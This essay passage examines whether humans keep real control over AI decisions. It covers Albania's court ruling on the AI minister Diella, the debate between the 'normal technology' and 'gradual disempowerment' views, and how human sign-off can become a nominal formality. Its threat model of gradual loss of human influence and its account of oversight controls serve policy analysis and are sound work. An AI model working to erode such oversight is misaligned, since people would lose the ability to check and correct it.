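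Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella, Albania's AI minister. They argued that only real people may hold government office and that an algorithm cannot answer to citizens. The court dismissed the case on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It found that it had no jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition raised. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court therefore did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

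The court considers Diella a software platform with no legal personality, not a member of the cabinet. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also set out the general principles that AI cannot replace or transfer powers that the law gives to officials, that institutions must guarantee human oversight, and that responsibility always stays with the official who holds the power.

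Diella therefore keeps the title of minister, but legal authority stays with humans. The ruling makes clear who is responsible for a bad contract, but not how closely that person must check Diella's work before signing.

### The case for a lasting brake

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They base their argument mainly on safety problems, regulation and how slowly organisations change, and only a little on public demand for a human decision-maker.

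They distinguish between progress in AI methods, product development and adoption, and expect adoption to stay slow even if methods improve very fast. They once listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

One reason is that complex systems fail in ways that tests miss. The health software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctor already suspected.

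Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to favour control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, pulled ahead of Cruise and Uber. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. If companies can make other people pay for accidents, regulation can make the companies pay instead, as it did in meatpacking and aviation.

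This argument is strongest for mistakes that people notice. A car hitting a pedestrian makes the news and costs the company money. A wrongly refused $350 claim usually does neither, and Cigna expected few people to appeal. An insurer may even profit from such errors, so market forces alone would not make it review refusals more carefully.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is also becoming dated. They cite an August 2024 estimate that generative AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of US working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, they may not resemble those of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also leaves out military AI, the area where the public most firmly opposes letting machines decide alone.

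### The case for erosion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, they need people less and have less incentive to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded mainly by oil, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less reason to listen to them.

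They expect competition to push companies and countries to delegate decisions to advanced AI. A company that insists on close human oversight would decide more slowly than its rivals and might lose business to them. A country that did the same could fall behind others.

If they are right, the ways people now demand a human decision-maker would weaken at the same time. Strikers would have less leverage once an employer could replace them with AI. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for looser rules and try to change public opinion. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly depend on AI to draft and explain laws. An automated police force would have fewer people who could refuse an unjust order.

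Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight, among other remedies, but expect these laws to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. A rule that only some countries adopt also gives the others an advantage.

Their argument describes incentives and possible futures, and its most severe outcomes depend on AI that can do almost any work. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Most Americans say they want slower progress, so voters would at least delay AI development if they got their way.

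The two sides disagree about four premises in particular:

| Premise | Lasting brake (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Erosion (Kulveit and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies win | Careful ones, because uncontrolled AI makes expensive mistakes | Those that delegate most, because oversight is slow |
| Whether people can supervise AI at scale | Yes, with audits, monitoring and automatic limits | Perhaps not, because it will be too fast and complex |
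| Whether regulation will hold | Yes, as it has in other dangerous industries | Only with international cooperation, because companies and countries gain by evading it |
| What happens to human work | More of it becomes controlling AI | Institutions need less and less of it |

The answer could differ between decisions. In aviation, an error is visible and expensive for the company that made it, which favours slower delegation. When an insurer wrongly refuses a small claim, the claimant often doesn't know there was an error, so the insurer has little reason to spend money on preventing it.

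Neither side thinks that careful human approval of each decision, which many people ask for, will usually survive on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a human must approve every decision, in most cases she will either become a "rubber stamp" or lose out to a less safe system that runs without her. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand over authority to AI whatever the law intends.

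### A human post without human judgement

Public demand might therefore keep people in their jobs while machines make the decisions. Some evidence supports this. Participants in the court study accepted a brief review about as readily as a thorough one. In Friis and Riley's survey, 94 percent favoured using current AI to help human workers, and nearly 96 percent favoured using a more advanced AI this way, according to SUFE. So an institution that meets resistance can keep its staff and describe the AI as their assistant.

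The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises business leaders to preserve "human touchpoints" in morally sensitive tasks and to present AI as assisting people rather than replacing them. The advice is reasonable if the human still does much of the work, but a company could also follow it by having a doctor sign refusals in batches.

Requiring an official to sign each decision hardly limits how many decisions an office can delegate, unless the official must also properly review them. For example, if a hypothetical benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day and an official must spend ten minutes on each, the office needs about 208 people working eight hours a day. If signing takes only five seconds, two people are enough.

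Suppose the office cares only about cost. Let r be the cost of a real review, s the cost of a nominal sign-off, p the chance that someone detects a nominal sign-off, and F what the office loses if that happens. It will keep real review only if:

p·F > r − s

If a real review costs $50, a signature without one costs $1, and the chance of detection is 1 percent, the office saves money by skipping the review unless getting caught would cost it more than $4,900 per case. Angry voters and customers can raise that loss, but they can do little about the chance of detection unless someone outside the office can inspect its records.

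Human workers are less likely to become a formality in some of the occupations that people most want to keep human. A nursery can't run with a childcare worker who only signs forms, and parents would soon notice. A therapist's clients would probably notice too. A hearing officer could more easily leave the decision to an AI, because a claimant sees her at the hearing but doesn't see how she reaches her decision afterwards. Public demand therefore protects human judgement much better in work that people can watch than in decisions that someone makes from a file.

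A human who holds the post but exercises no judgement still adds some safety, because she can refuse to sign. But if she has not decided a case herself for years, she may be unable to take over when the system fails. By contrast, the bail judges who carried on without their risk tool during the pandemic had still been making decisions while they used it.

She would also struggle to detect a fault that affects thousands of people. If the software wrongly refuses everyone who has recently changed address, each refusal may look plausible by itself. Only someone who compares many cases would see the pattern. The number of officials stays the same, so a government that measured human control by counting them would not notice that it had lost some of that control. Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI.

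Narayanan and Kapoor would replace approval of every case with controls such as regular audits, monitoring for unusual behaviour, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety limit, and decisions that people can reverse. A small team that could stop the benefits software and reopen every affected refusal would probably protect claimants better than two people signing 10,000 decisions a day. It might also satisfy the eight in ten Americans who want AI under human control. But if signatures reassure the public first, there may be little pressure to create such a team. Albania's Constitutional Court did say that institutions must be able to suspend an AI system when its data may have been manipulated.
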